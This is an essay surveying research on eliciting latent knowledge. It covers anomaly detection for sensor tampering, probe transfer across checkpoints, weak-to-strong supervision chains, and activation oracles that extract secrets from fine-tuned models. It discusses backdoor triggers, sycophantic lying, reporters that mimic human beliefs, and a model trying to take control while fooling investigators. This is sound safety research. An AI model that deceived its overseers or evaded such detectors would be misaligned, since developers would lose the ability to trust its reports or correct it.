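Unlike ordinary anomaly detection, which looks for unusual inputs, mechanistic anomaly detection looks for unusual processing inside the predictor, so it can accept a strange input and flag an ordinary-looking one. An algorithm must be able to find and apply an explanation of the predictor's normal behavior, but a person doesn't need to understand it, so nobody has to translate the predictor's concepts.

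A real predictor will have many reasons for expecting to see the diamond, and the developers won't know which are bad. Christiano's rule relies on the developers having kept tampering rare in the training cases. They choose a number $\varepsilon$ that is larger than the fraction of those cases that involve tampering. A set of reasons counts as "plausibly good" if it accounts for at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the cases. The developers reject a new plan if at least one plausibly good set doesn't account for the forecast for that plan. The shares below are invented, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1%.

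| Reason the diamond appears on camera | Share of training cases | Share left without this reason | New plan that relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 97% | 3% | Accept |
| The lock stops a thief | 2.95% | 97.05% | Accept |
| A guard returns it before the next frame | 0.04% | 99.96% | Reject |
| Someone has tampered with the camera | 0.01% | 99.99% | Reject |

The rule catches the tampering without anyone having identified it, but it also rejects the rare case of the helpful guard. Christiano considers such false alarms manageable. He is more worried about good plans that work in ways absent from the training cases. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in training, the detector would flag a brilliant new defence as well as a hacked camera, because both are unfamiliar reasons for the diamond to appear safe. A former member of ARC's team expects false alarms to be common,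 perhaps occurring whenever a thief brings a slightly different kind of drill.

Christiano worked through a small example in the Game of Life in December 2022. Scientists who don't know the rules of the game have two sensors, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each sensor detects a live cell on 0.1% of steps, so by chance A would detect one and B would detect another exactly 100 steps later at a rate of 0.0001%. The actual rate is 0.01%, a hundred times higher. The scientists train a model that reproduces this pattern, then look for an argument about the model's workings that explains it. An argument that treats the cells as independent explains none of the increase. An argument that five particular cells sometimes come alive together near A, and that nothing then gets in the way, predicts a rate of about 0.004%, which covers most of the gap between the chance rate and the actual rate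 on a logarithmic scale. To judge a new case, an algorithm checks whether those five cells appeared and the path was clear, which detects a glider without the scientists needing to know what a glider is made of.

The example also shows the problem with novelty. Some patterns in the Game of Life produce a steady stream of gliders. These gliders are real, but the detector will reject them if the explanation includes the way gliders normally form, which is by chance at the start.

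To fix this, Christiano proposes using two sensors to identify the event that matters. Suppose a pressure plate under the diamond confirms what the camera shows. In the training cases, the two readings match because the diamond's presence causes both. The developers require an explanation to account for each reading separately in the new case, and check whether it could do so without accounting for the match. If the new case involves a new defence, it can't, because both readings still depend on the diamond's presence, which the explanation already links to the match. If a thief has tampered with the sensors, it can, because tampering with the camera explains one reading and tampering with the plate explains the other. ARC mostly set this idea aside until it had a better account of explanations.

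For a predictor with two modes, anomaly detection has a clear advantage over a sequence of reporters. The developers find a new explanation for each predictor, so a failure at $M_6$ doesn't carry over to $M_7$. But detection still depends on the weight of the new mode. In the frozen-camera case, the old mode forecasts the diamond for the usual reason, and only the new mode forecasts it because of the frozen picture. If the new mode has a weight of 0.01, the usual reason accounts for 99% of the forecast, and the detector would have to react to the remaining 1%. Detection gets easier as that weight grows, even though a mixed reporter gets worse.

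There is some evidence from language models, though it comes from simple detectors that don't use full explanations. Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested various detectors on models trained to behave differently in certain contexts. Some detectors separated normal from abnormal cases well on some tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks. The researchers think such methods may be useful when the stakes are low, but need to improve before anyone relies on them when the stakes are higher.

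### What became of ARC's programme

In 2022 ARC was working almost entirely on this approach. It had split the problem into defining an explanation, using one to detect anomalies, and finding one for a real network. Christiano thought there was a good chance that the last would be impossible.

ARC has since moved to a more concrete goal, which it set out in *Competing with sampling* (2025). A network's average behavior is usually estimated by running it on many random inputs. With $n$ runs, the expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by $n$. ARC's "matching sampling principle" holds that, given a suitable explanation of the network's structure, a method that reasons from that structure can do at least as well in the same time. The benefit should be greatest for rare disasters. If a disaster requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million,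 it takes about $10^{18}$ random runs to see one. Someone who knows that the conditions are independent can estimate each condition's probability separately, with about three million runs in all.

One version of the principle resembles a sequence of reporters in that it relies on more than the final model. A second algorithm follows the training run and builds up the explanation as the network's structure forms, using about as much computation as the training itself. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a later account by one of ARC's researchers, explains why following the training might be needed. Cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its finished code reveals nothing beyond what it outputs for each input. If a network's workings could be obscured like this in its weights, only someone who had followed the training would have a chance of understanding them.

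The results so far are for much simpler systems than a SmartVault predictor. In 2025 ARC reported a method that matched sampling for networks with random weights, though a proof was still in progress. It also reported partial results for a two-layer network with only its second layer trained.

*A Mike's-Eye View* lists anomaly detection as an optional part of the plan and describes it as mostly on the back burner. Its author writes that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that he can't begin to explain how it would work, although many of his colleagues remain optimistic.

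Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He thinks that if the approach fails, ARC may well find out within 6 to 12 months. He considers it very likely that good explanations of neural networks exist, but thinks there is a less than even chance that finding them is practical. ARC can't yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks it studies.

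Christiano still expects explanations to help developers train models on the causes of what they observe, but says ARC has not spent much time on this recently, because finding explanations at all is probably harder. In the discussion below the post, he describes what a good estimator could do without such training. Developers could ask it how likely they would be to find something horribly wrong if they investigated, and the estimate would jump when a model began trying to take control, unless the model could also fool the investigation. In that case, he says, ARC would have to return to the problem of referring to the causes of observations and not just the observations themselves.

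## Measurements of how internal representations change with training and size

If neighbouring predictors represent the world in similar ways, an honest reporter should need only small updates from one predictor to the next. To measure those updates directly, researchers would need a reporter they already know to be honest, so the evidence is indirect. It mostly concerns how much a network's internal representations change during training, and how closely one network's representations resemble another's.

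### Clocks and pizzas

Early evidence that similar networks can solve the same task in different ways came from modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a 12-hour clock, where 8 + 6 = 2. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, the type of network used in language models, to add numbers modulo 59. Many of these networks learned to place the numbers around a circle, then used one of two algorithms to add them.

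In the Clock algorithm, the network adds the angles of the two numbers and reads off the number at the resulting angle. This requires multiplying coordinates, since $\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$. Attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions, can do the multiplication.

In the Pizza algorithm, the network finds the midpoint between the two numbers it is adding. On a 12-hour clock face, the midpoints of 1 and 5 and of 2 and 4 both lie in the direction of 3. The midpoint of 8 and 10 lies in the direction of 9, on the same line through the centre. All three pairs add up to 6 on the clock, and every other sum has its own line. Finding the right line takes only absolute values, which a network's simpler layers compute easily. But the method fails for numbers directly opposite each other, because their midpoint is always the centre. For example,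 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10.

Networks compensate by running several copies of the algorithm on circles that order the numbers differently. In one Pizza network, a single circle gave the right answer for 32.8% of sums, and three together did so for 91.4%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a network could also run the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others, but they did not demonstrate this.

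They then varied how much the networks could use attention, from a fixed pattern to ordinary attention. The networks mostly learned the Pizza below a certain level of attention and the Clock above it, with a fairly sharp change between the two. Wider networks needed more attention to learn the Clock, so widening a network could switch it from the Clock to the Pizza.

This seemed to be a problem for a series of predictors of increasing size, because two neighbouring predictors might need quite different reporters even though both add perfectly. But each result came from a separate training run, so the experiment doesn't show a single network changing its algorithm. Only about a third of the one-layer networks met the researchers' standard for a circular representation, and the researchers left the rest for later work.

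Later studies have mostly rejected the idea that the two algorithms are fundamentally different. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) found that Clock and Pizza networks both use an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only number below 15 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. In the networks, each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced candidates, and together the groups pick out one.

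In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of networks and re-examined two from the original study. They grouped the neurons that use the same circle and analyzed each group as a whole. In both the Clock and the Pizza network, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation, and the points formed the same kind of disc. They concluded that the Clock, as first described, doesn't arise naturally.

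They did find a different shape, a torus (the surface of a ring doughnut) in four dimensions, in networks that receive the two numbers side by side instead of combined. Adding the first coordinate to the third, and the second to the fourth, turns the torus into the disc.

In this example the reporter would need only a small update, since one that reads the disc could read the torus after two additions, even though the shapes look quite different. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues studied only modular addition, where the networks' concepts are unusually easy to write down. Still, their result shows that the number of algorithms is a poor guide to how much a reporter must change.

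A single network can also acquire a second method during training. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) recounts a finding by Nanda and colleagues that training on modular addition has three phases: memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup. Before the cleanup, the network contains both memorised answers and a general method. This resembles the ARC counterexample in which a new mode gradually replaces an old one. However, the general method here uses numbers on circles, which *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes as a robust regularity across studies of the task, so a translator for it would be short. The example makes it plausible that a second mode could develop, but it doesn't show that the mode would be hard to translate.

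### Following features from one checkpoint to the next

Checkpoints come from a single training run, so they should resemble each other more than separately trained networks do. To compare them in detail, researchers break a network's activations into features. Each feature is a direction in activation space that ideally corresponds to one recognisable thing, such as a plural noun. A sparse autoencoder, which is a small network, learns a large dictionary of features and rebuilds the activations for each piece of text from a few of them. But if researchers train a separate autoencoder on each checkpoint, they have to work out which features match across checkpoints.

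A crosscoder avoids this by learning one dictionary for all the checkpoints. It rebuilds the activations of checkpoint $k$ on text $x$ as

$\hat a_k(x) = b_k + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_{i,k}.$

Here $b_k$ is a constant for the checkpoint, and $f_i(x)$ is how strongly feature $i$ responds to the text. This response is the same for every checkpoint, but the feature's direction $d_{i,k}$ can change. If a checkpoint lacks the feature, a penalty in training shrinks $d_{i,k}$ almost to zero. The length of $d_{i,k}$ therefore shows when a feature appears or disappears, and its angle shows how far the feature has rotated.

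Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, applied this method to 32 checkpoints each of the open language models Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. Some features were present in the randomly initialized models and later faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000, some gradually and some abruptly. Once formed, most lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. About a third of the checkpoints came from before step 1,000, so a feature that formed around that step and lasted that long survived nearly to the end of training.

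Around step 1,000, most features also rotated to directions nearly perpendicular to their earlier ones. They rotated more slowly afterwards, and their final directions still noticeably resembled those from just after this rotation.

These results support small updates for a sequence that starts after this turn. Starting earlier would gain little. Ge and colleagues found that before the turn the network had learned almost nothing except how often words and pairs of words occur, so a predictor at that stage would not represent the labelled situations well enough for its reporter to be honest.

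More complex features tended to peak later, although the correlation was only 0.31 in a sample of 100. Features that recognise a repeated phrase and help continue it mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This is mildly discouraging because a sequence of reporters is most likely to fail on concepts that appear late and need a long dictionary entry to translate.

The choice of checkpoints can strongly affect what a crosscoder finds. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) used one to study the part of Pythia-1B that turns final activations into word predictions. With the earliest checkpoints included, 24.1% of features peaked early and then decayed. In a new crosscoder fitted without the checkpoints before step 256, the share fell to 0.02%. Pythia-1B was the same in both cases, so a count of disappearing features is not a direct measure of how much a reporter must relearn.

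Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, trained separate autoencoders at seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, then matched features that responded to the same words. New features appeared about forty times less often per step after the first 1% of training. Features that responded more broadly were much more likely to survive. Of the features in Pythia-160M at step 1,000, 43% of the broadest quarter survived to the end, compared with 0.6% of the narrowest quarter. The figures for Pythia-410M were 38% and 0.4%.

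Some of this turnover may occur because separate autoencoders divide similar activations differently. But if the pattern is real, it is worrying for the SmartVault. The owner would want to ask about rare kinds of tampering, and features for rare events are likely to be narrow, so they may be the least stable.

Stecher and colleagues identified about fifty of the most persistent features, whose responses had largely settled by step 1,000 but whose directions kept changing. Removing these features from the final Pythia-160M raised its prediction loss by 0.90 nats. Keeping them but using their directions from step 1,000 raised it by 0.96. Using only the old rules for detecting them, which is closer to what an outdated reporter would do, raised it by 0.58.

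So a concept can remain in the predictor even when a reporter that reads it in the old way stops working. The reporter needs a smaller update if the features rotate together, because a single rotation could correct many dictionary entries at once. If each feature rotates in its own way, the reporter has to relearn them separately.

Abrupt gains in ability can also look more gradual when checkpoints from within the jump are examined. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) studied how three language models with about a billion parameters each learned grammar. Pythia-1B's accuracy at matching verbs to their subjects rose from about 50%, which is chance, to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training, a span of little more than 1% of the full run. A checkpoint from partway through the jump suggested that the model had learned to handle irregular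 plurals before harder sentences with distracting clauses. This supports the hope that a reporter could learn a new translation in pieces.

Accuracy then stayed level, but the features behind it kept changing. Bayazit and colleagues estimated how much each feature contributed to the right answers at different checkpoints. Many contributed at both 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, but others mattered almost entirely at one or the other. For example, a feature for prepositions had 99% of its measured effect at the last checkpoint. Developers therefore can't assume that a reporter needs no update just because the model's predictions are stable. Still, a preposition feature is a much smaller change than a new way of predicting the world, and would probably be simple to translate.

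Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) found in *The Birth of Knowledge* that features for particular subjects emerge at thresholds in both training time and model size. A series of predictors at a few widely spaced sizes could therefore skip from one that lacks a concept to one that already represents it well.

### Reusing a probe on a changed model

A linear probe is about the simplest possible reporter. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results, and answers "yes" if the total is above a threshold. If a probe trained on one model also works on another, it needs no update.

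In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to recognise harmful requests in four base models, which had learned only to predict text, then applied each probe unchanged to two models trained further from the same base. One was a distilled model, trained on reasoning written by a stronger model, and the other was a chat model. The table gives the probability that a probe ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is chance. "New" is a probe trained on the later model itself. The angle is how far the direction from the average harmless request to the average harmful one rotated between the base model and the later model.

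| Base model | Base | Distilled, unchanged probe | Distilled, new probe | Angle | Chat, unchanged probe | Chat, new probe | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 34.9° | 0.872 | 0.899 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 35.1° | 0.925 | 0.948 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 31.2° | 0.926 | 0.951 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 30.5° | 0.938 | 0.948 | 17.1° |

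Training a new probe would have improved the score by at most 0.033. The rotation matters so little partly because a probe's output depends on only one combination of the activations, so changes at right angles to that combination don't affect it. This measurement is the most direct support here for small updates, though it covers only one question and models of the same size.

The probes' faults also carried over to the distilled models. On a separate set of harmless requests that sound alarming, the original probes flagged 29% to 42% as harmful, because they were partly detecting whether a request sounded dangerous rather than whether it was. On the distilled models, they flagged 38% to 68%. A probe can therefore rank requests about as well on a new model even though its yes-or-no answers change, and even if it never picked up the property it was meant to detect.

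Probes for truth have also transferred well. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) trained probes on the base version of Mistral-7B and tested them on the version trained to follow instructions. On statements about cities, the transferred probe was 95.8% accurate, and a probe trained directly on the instruction-following version was 95.9% accurate. On Spanish–English translations, the transferred probe did better, at 88.8% against 84.1%.

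Further training can change how a model's concepts relate to each other. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested how well probes transfer between sycophantic lying, where a model tells users what they want to hear, and other kinds of falsehood. They transferred fairly well in base models but much less well in chat models. A reporter that recognised all these falsehoods by one rule in the base model might therefore need an extra rule for sycophantic lying in the chat model. That rule would cover the kind of case ELK is concerned with, where a model's output differs from what it represents internally.

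Transfer is harder between models trained separately from the start. Tsatsos recounts a 2024 experiment at Anthropic on models with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour. A direction that detected the trigger worked across models built from the same base model, but not across models built from different ones. This is a reason to use checkpoints from one training run, rather than separately trained models, as the series of predictors.

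Tsatsos did not test larger successors. A probe for a model with 4,096 activations per layer can't be applied to a layer with 5,120, so developers would need a map from the new activations to the old ones. A linear map would contain about 21 million numbers. Applying it and then the probe is equivalent to applying a new linear probe with 5,120 weights, so for a single question the resulting reporter is no simpler than a newly trained probe. However, developers can fit the map without labels and reuse it for many questions. Like the maps between neighbouring predictors, it may lose information that only the larger model represents.

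### Whether larger models converge

If capable models all represented the world in the same way, later updates would be small even between separate training runs. Huh and colleagues proposed something like this in 2024. In their Platonic Representation Hypothesis, they argued that models' representations become more alike as the models improve, despite differences in architecture and training data, because the models are learning about the same reality. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming".

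Much of this evidence comes from giving two models the same inputs and comparing each input's nearest neighbours in the two models. An input's nearest neighbours are the other inputs with the most similar activations. The more the neighbours overlap, the more similar the models' representations are. Another common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares how similar every pair of inputs is in one model with how similar it is in the other.

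*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) is the main technical critique. As *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarises it, larger models can get higher similarity scores merely because of their size, and comparing many layers inflates the scores further. The critics shuffled the data to estimate the scores that chance would produce, and adjusted for them. The upward trend in CKA and other global measures then largely disappeared. Larger models still matched each other more closely in which inputs were close neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were.

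*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that the adjustment may have removed the global trend, because the critics applied it to the best score over many layers. The paper treats global convergence as an open question. It also answers another critique, which found that neighbour lists agree much less when researchers use more inputs. The paper argues that at least part of this drop comes from keeping the lists the same length, so that a larger set of inputs tests agreement over shorter distances.

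A high similarity score may also have little to do with what models have learned. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found an average CKA of 0.612 between trained models, but 0.864 between untrained ones with random parameters. It attributes much of the similarity to shared architecture. It also found that models converged mainly in how they process inputs, not in how they reason from them. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that larger models offer more opportunities for accidental similarity.

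I wouldn't rest a safety argument on this debate, and the strategy doesn't have to.

Training a sequence of reporters requires each predictor to resemble the one before it, which is a weaker requirement than all capable models becoming alike. Even if two predictors agree about which inputs are close neighbours, a linear probe may not transfer between them, because a probe depends on how the activations are arranged as a whole. Most research on convergence concerns models of still images and text. According to *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026), researchers have hardly studied convergence in models that predict the results of actions, such as the SmartVault's predictor.

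### What a similarity score can miss

Average similarity can miss a new mode of prediction. Suppose a predictor keeps all its old activations and adds a new mode at right angles to them, with 1% of the total squared length. The cosine similarity between the old and new activations, where 1 means the same direction, is then $\sqrt{0.99}$, or about 0.995. The two predictors look almost identical by this measure, but an honest reporter may need a complete translator for the new mode. Tsatsos measured similarities of at least 0.9998 between some base models and versions trained further by reinforcement learning. Even at 0.9998, a new component could have 0.04% of the squared length.

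Probe studies are also biased toward concepts that transfer easily. Researchers need labels to train and test a probe, so they choose concepts people can judge, such as whether a statement about a city is true. A network trained on human text is likely to represent these concepts early and keep using them. It is less likely to keep a stable, human-like representation of a kind of tampering that no person has thought of. Crosscoders don't need labels, but they reconstruct activations imperfectly and could miss a small new mode.

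Finally, a sequence of reporters stays honest only if updating the honest reporter is simpler than switching to a human simulator, and these studies don't measure how complex either change is. If a probe transfers unchanged, the honest update may be small, but a classifier that predicts what people would believe might transfer just as well. A more direct test would use a network whose internal variables are already understood, such as one trained on modular addition. Researchers could train an honest reporter on one checkpoint, then compare how much it must change to stay honest at the next checkpoint with how much it must change to become a human simulator.

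## Experiments with chains of supervision and with trained reporters

Measurements of representations can't show whether a reporter trained on easy questions stays honest on hard ones. Researchers can test this if they know the answers to the hard questions and keep those answers out of the reporter's training data. The experiments closest to the strategy either use a chain of models, each supervising the next, or train a reporter for one finished model.

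### Chains in which each model labels data for the next

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) replaced the human supervisor with a small language model. They fine-tuned it on correct labels for a task, then used it to label new examples, some of which it got wrong. They trained a larger model, the student, on these labels. To find out how well the student could have done, they also fine-tuned a copy of the larger model on correct labels.

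Their main measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR). If $A$ stands for accuracy,

$\text{PGR} = \dfrac{A_{\text{student}} - A_{\text{supervisor}}}{A_{\text{ceiling}} - A_{\text{supervisor}}}.$

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the copy trained on correct labels 90%, the PGR is 0.5. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly, mistakes included, would have a PGR of zero. Such a student is the equivalent of a human simulator, one of the failures that Burns and colleagues say concern them.

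"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" tested models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining computation spanned seven orders of magnitude. Stronger models, the students, were trained on labels from weaker models, the supervisors. The paper measured how much of the gap each student recovered between its supervisor's performance and its own performance when trained on correct labels. On 22 language tasks, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, students could recover more than 40% when the supervisor was only a little smaller, but close to none with the smallest supervisors. When predicting which ChatGPT replies people prefer, students usually recovered about 10%. With the supervisor held fixed, larger students recovered more of the gap on the language tasks and less of it on chess.

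The chess results suggested that several small steps might work better than one large one. Burns and colleagues put two intermediate models between the first supervisor and the final student, and had each model label the data for the next. This clearly improved the results on chess, especially for the largest students. Preliminary trials showed only small improvements on the language tasks and none on predicting preferences. Burns and colleagues think this makes sense, because chess was the only task where students recovered less as the gap in size between supervisor and student widened.

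On the language tasks, adding a term to the loss worked better than using intermediate models. The term reinforced the student's confidence in its own answers, even where they contradicted the labels. When the smallest supervisor trained the largest student directly, it raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%.

Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, ran a longer chain on chess puzzles, using open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They also added a filter, a simple reporter consisting of a small network that reads the teacher's activations and estimates whether the teacher's answer is right. When they applied it to the smallest teacher, about 95% of the labels it kept were correct. The chain improved the final student's accuracy over a single jump by 1 percentage point without the filter and by 4.1 points with it.

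The filtered chain did better than training on the puzzles' official solutions, with 48.2% against 40.0%, which Uzunoğlu and colleagues attribute mainly to the choice of examples. But the filter had learned from puzzles with known solutions, and the SmartVault's owner would have no solutions to train it on for the cases that matter most. The filter also worked less well when they moved it to a different kind of task, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess.

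A chain can also do slightly worse than direct supervision by the smallest model. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation*, studied mathematics problems with models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They trained only the smallest model by reinforcement learning. Each larger model then wrote its own solutions and learned from the probability that the previous model assigned to each word in them. They ran eight chains, five with this method and three with a variant that rewards the student for following the change that reinforcement learning had made in its teacher. All eight peaked below a student that had learned directly from the smallest model.

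| Task | Final student | Single jump | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language tasks (Burns and colleagues) | GPT-4 family | – | Slightly better |
| Chess (Burns and colleagues) | GPT-4 family | – | Clearly better |
| Predicting preferences (Burns and colleagues) | GPT-4 family | – | No better |
| Chess, no filter (Uzunoğlu and colleagues) | 14 billion parameters | 38.1% | 39.1% |
| Chess, filtered labels (Uzunoğlu and colleagues) | 14 billion parameters | 44.1% | 48.2% |
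| Mathematics (Bao and colleagues) | 14 billion parameters | 77.7% | 76.8% |
| Mathematics, variant (Bao and colleagues) | 14 billion parameters | 79.9% | 79.4% |

The losses in mathematics are small. With about 6,300 test problems, chance could easily move a score by half a point, so the consistency across eight chains is more convincing than any single difference. More surprisingly, a student with 3 billion parameters learned slightly less from the chain's 1.5-billion-parameter model, which scored 53.0%, than from the smallest model, which scored 39.8%, so a teacher's accuracy was a poor guide to how much its student would learn.

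In these chains, each student starts from its own pretrained parameters and learns only from the previous model's outputs. It doesn't inherit the previous model's method of producing them, and nothing penalises it for using a different one. In a sequence of reporters, by contrast, each stage passes the reporter itself to the next, and training keeps using the original human labels.

Mistakes also spread differently. Burns and colleagues point out that a student with unlimited data would learn to reproduce its supervisor's labels exactly, so its PGR would fall to zero. They saw early signs of this when the gap between the models was large, as the student's accuracy often rose and then started to fall during the first pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by 15 percentage points, but finding that moment required the correct answers.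 A sequence of reporters avoids this problem as long as the human labels are correct, because an honest reporter then fits them too.

So the chess results make it more plausible that small steps can preserve something a large step would lose, but they don't show that small steps preserve honesty. By the same reasoning, the failure in mathematics is only weak evidence against the strategy.

Another result from Bao and colleagues is more relevant here. Before the main training, they gave some students one pass through solutions written by the smallest model. This brought every student down to about that model's level, which cost the largest student 32 points. Even after the main training, the largest student's best score was 19.4 points lower than without the extra pass, while a student with 3 billion parameters lost only 6.6. The early phase of imitation did lasting damage even without a penalty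 on change, and a sequence of reporters would add such a penalty. This is a good reason to test the first reporter thoroughly.

Imitation may also be a smaller problem in these experiments than it would be for a reporter. Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones did. They warn that a language model may not already represent how a weaker model goes wrong, whereas a very capable model will probably represent human behaviour well. Their students had also seen much human-level work in pretraining, which may have made the right answers unusually easy to elicit.

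### Probes trained on easy questions and tested on hard ones

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, designed a benchmark specifically for ELK. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 12 sets of yes-or-no questions, which gave 96 "quirky" models. Each learned to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to follow a wrong rule when the name was Bob. In the addition task, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he rejects 25 + 13 = 38 and accepts 25 + 13 = 48.

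The researchers then trained linear probes on the models' activations, using only prompts with Alice and the easiest quarter of the questions. They tested the probes on prompts with Bob and the hardest quarter. A probe can fit the training data by reading off either the correct answer or the answer the model is about to give, since these are the same for Alice. The two answers differ for Bob, much as the direct translator and the human simulator give different answers when the camera's picture is frozen.

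They scored each probe by how reliably it ranked true statements above false ones, where 0.5 is again chance. On Bob's hard questions, a probe trained on his own answers scored 0.53. A probe trained on correct answers to Alice's hard questions scored 0.87. The best method that used only Alice's easy questions scored 0.79 on Bob's hard ones, recovering about 75% of the gap between those two scores. It recovered 40% on science questions and over 90% on judging the sentiment of reviews. On two tasks the gap was too small for the percentage to be very meaningful.

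This is encouraging, and the share recovered increased with the capability of the base model. The worry in the ELK report, by contrast, is that honest answers become harder to get as predictors improve. But the models had at most 12 billion parameters, and a linear probe is too simple to contain its own human simulator, so it could only find one that the model had already computed.

The result also depended on which layer the probe read. Probes on middle layers usually tracked the truth, while those on later layers sometimes tracked what the model was about to say. The researchers therefore chose the earliest layer at which a probe did nearly as well on familiar questions as at the best layer. The layer where the truth is easiest to read might differ from one predictor to the next in a sequence. A reporter that kept reading the same layer could then become dishonest without any change to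 its parameters, and a penalty on change would not detect this.

A probe that reported the model's output would have done badly on this benchmark, but one that predicted what Alice would say would have done as well as an honest probe, because Alice answers the hard questions correctly too. The SmartVault's labellers are more like an Alice who starts making Bob's kind of mistake once the questions get hard, and none of the benchmark's characters behaves like that. The experiment therefore rules out a reporter that repeats the model's output, but doesn't test for the more worrying kind, which predicts what the labellers would say.

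Mallen and colleagues also tried two methods that look for a direction along which a statement and its negation get opposite scores, using labels only to decide which end means "true". Each recovered 54% of the gap on average when trained on Alice's easy questions, but the averages fell to 15% and 36% when the training data covered all the questions, including Bob's hard ones. This favours the strategy's reliance on a limited set of trusted questions.

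EleutherAI, where Mallen and some of his colleagues worked, later published results for a more elaborate method called VINC-S. It looks for a direction along which scores differ widely between statements, stay the same when a statement is paraphrased, reverse when it is negated, and separate statements that people have labelled true from those labelled false. Averaged over all layers, the best version scored 0.648 on Bob's hard questions. A simpler method, which takes the direction from the average false statement to the average true one, scored 0.63, and an earlier unsupervised method scored 0.611. The group describes the empirical side of the project as largely unsuccessful.

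The paraphrase criterion seemed slightly useful at best, and the negation criterion made results worse when all layers were included. Even if both had worked, they would not have ruled out a human simulator. A person's beliefs also stay the same when a statement is paraphrased and reverse when it is negated, so a reporter that predicts those beliefs meets the criteria as well as an honest one does.

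### Language models that answer questions about activations

LatentQA, which Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced in 2024, is closer than a linear probe to the reporter in the ELK report, which answers many questions in ordinary language rather than just one. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, researchers prompt a model to take on some attribute, such as a persona, and record the model's activations. They then train a second language model to answer questions about the attribute from those activations. Another language model writes the prompts, questions and answers.

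The truth is known here because the prompt contains it, but this also lets a reporter succeed without reading anything hidden. It can reconstruct the prompt from the activations and then answer as any reader of the prompt would. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, call this problem text inversion. It is the closest counterpart to the human simulator in any of these experiments, because the reporter uses the activations only to recover what a person could have seen. It is also unclear whether others can repeat the results, since *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) describes a failed attempt to reproduce LatentQA from its released code and trained model.

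In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained such reporters on a wider range of tasks. An Activation Oracle is a copy of the model under study with a small set of additional trained parameters. The researchers insert the model's activations at placeholder positions in the oracle's prompt, then add a question. They trained the oracle on about a million examples, including questions about system prompts, seven classification tasks, and predicting the text just before or after the recorded activations.

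They then tested the oracles on models that other researchers had fine-tuned to hold secrets. One kind plays Taboo, giving hints about a secret word without saying it. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) had introduced these models, whose secret word appears in neither the prompt nor the training data. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. In a second task, the model had to follow a coded instruction without revealing it. The oracle identified the instruction in 59% of cases, compared with 52% for the earlier methods.

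These tests include one step of a sequence of reporters. Karvonen and colleagues trained each oracle on activations from the original model and applied it, unchanged, to the fine-tuned one. Where this succeeded, the oracle reported a fact that only the fine-tuned model had learned, so the honest update required no change to the reporter. The step was small, though, and reporting a secret word such as "moon" does not require the reporter to learn to translate a new concept.

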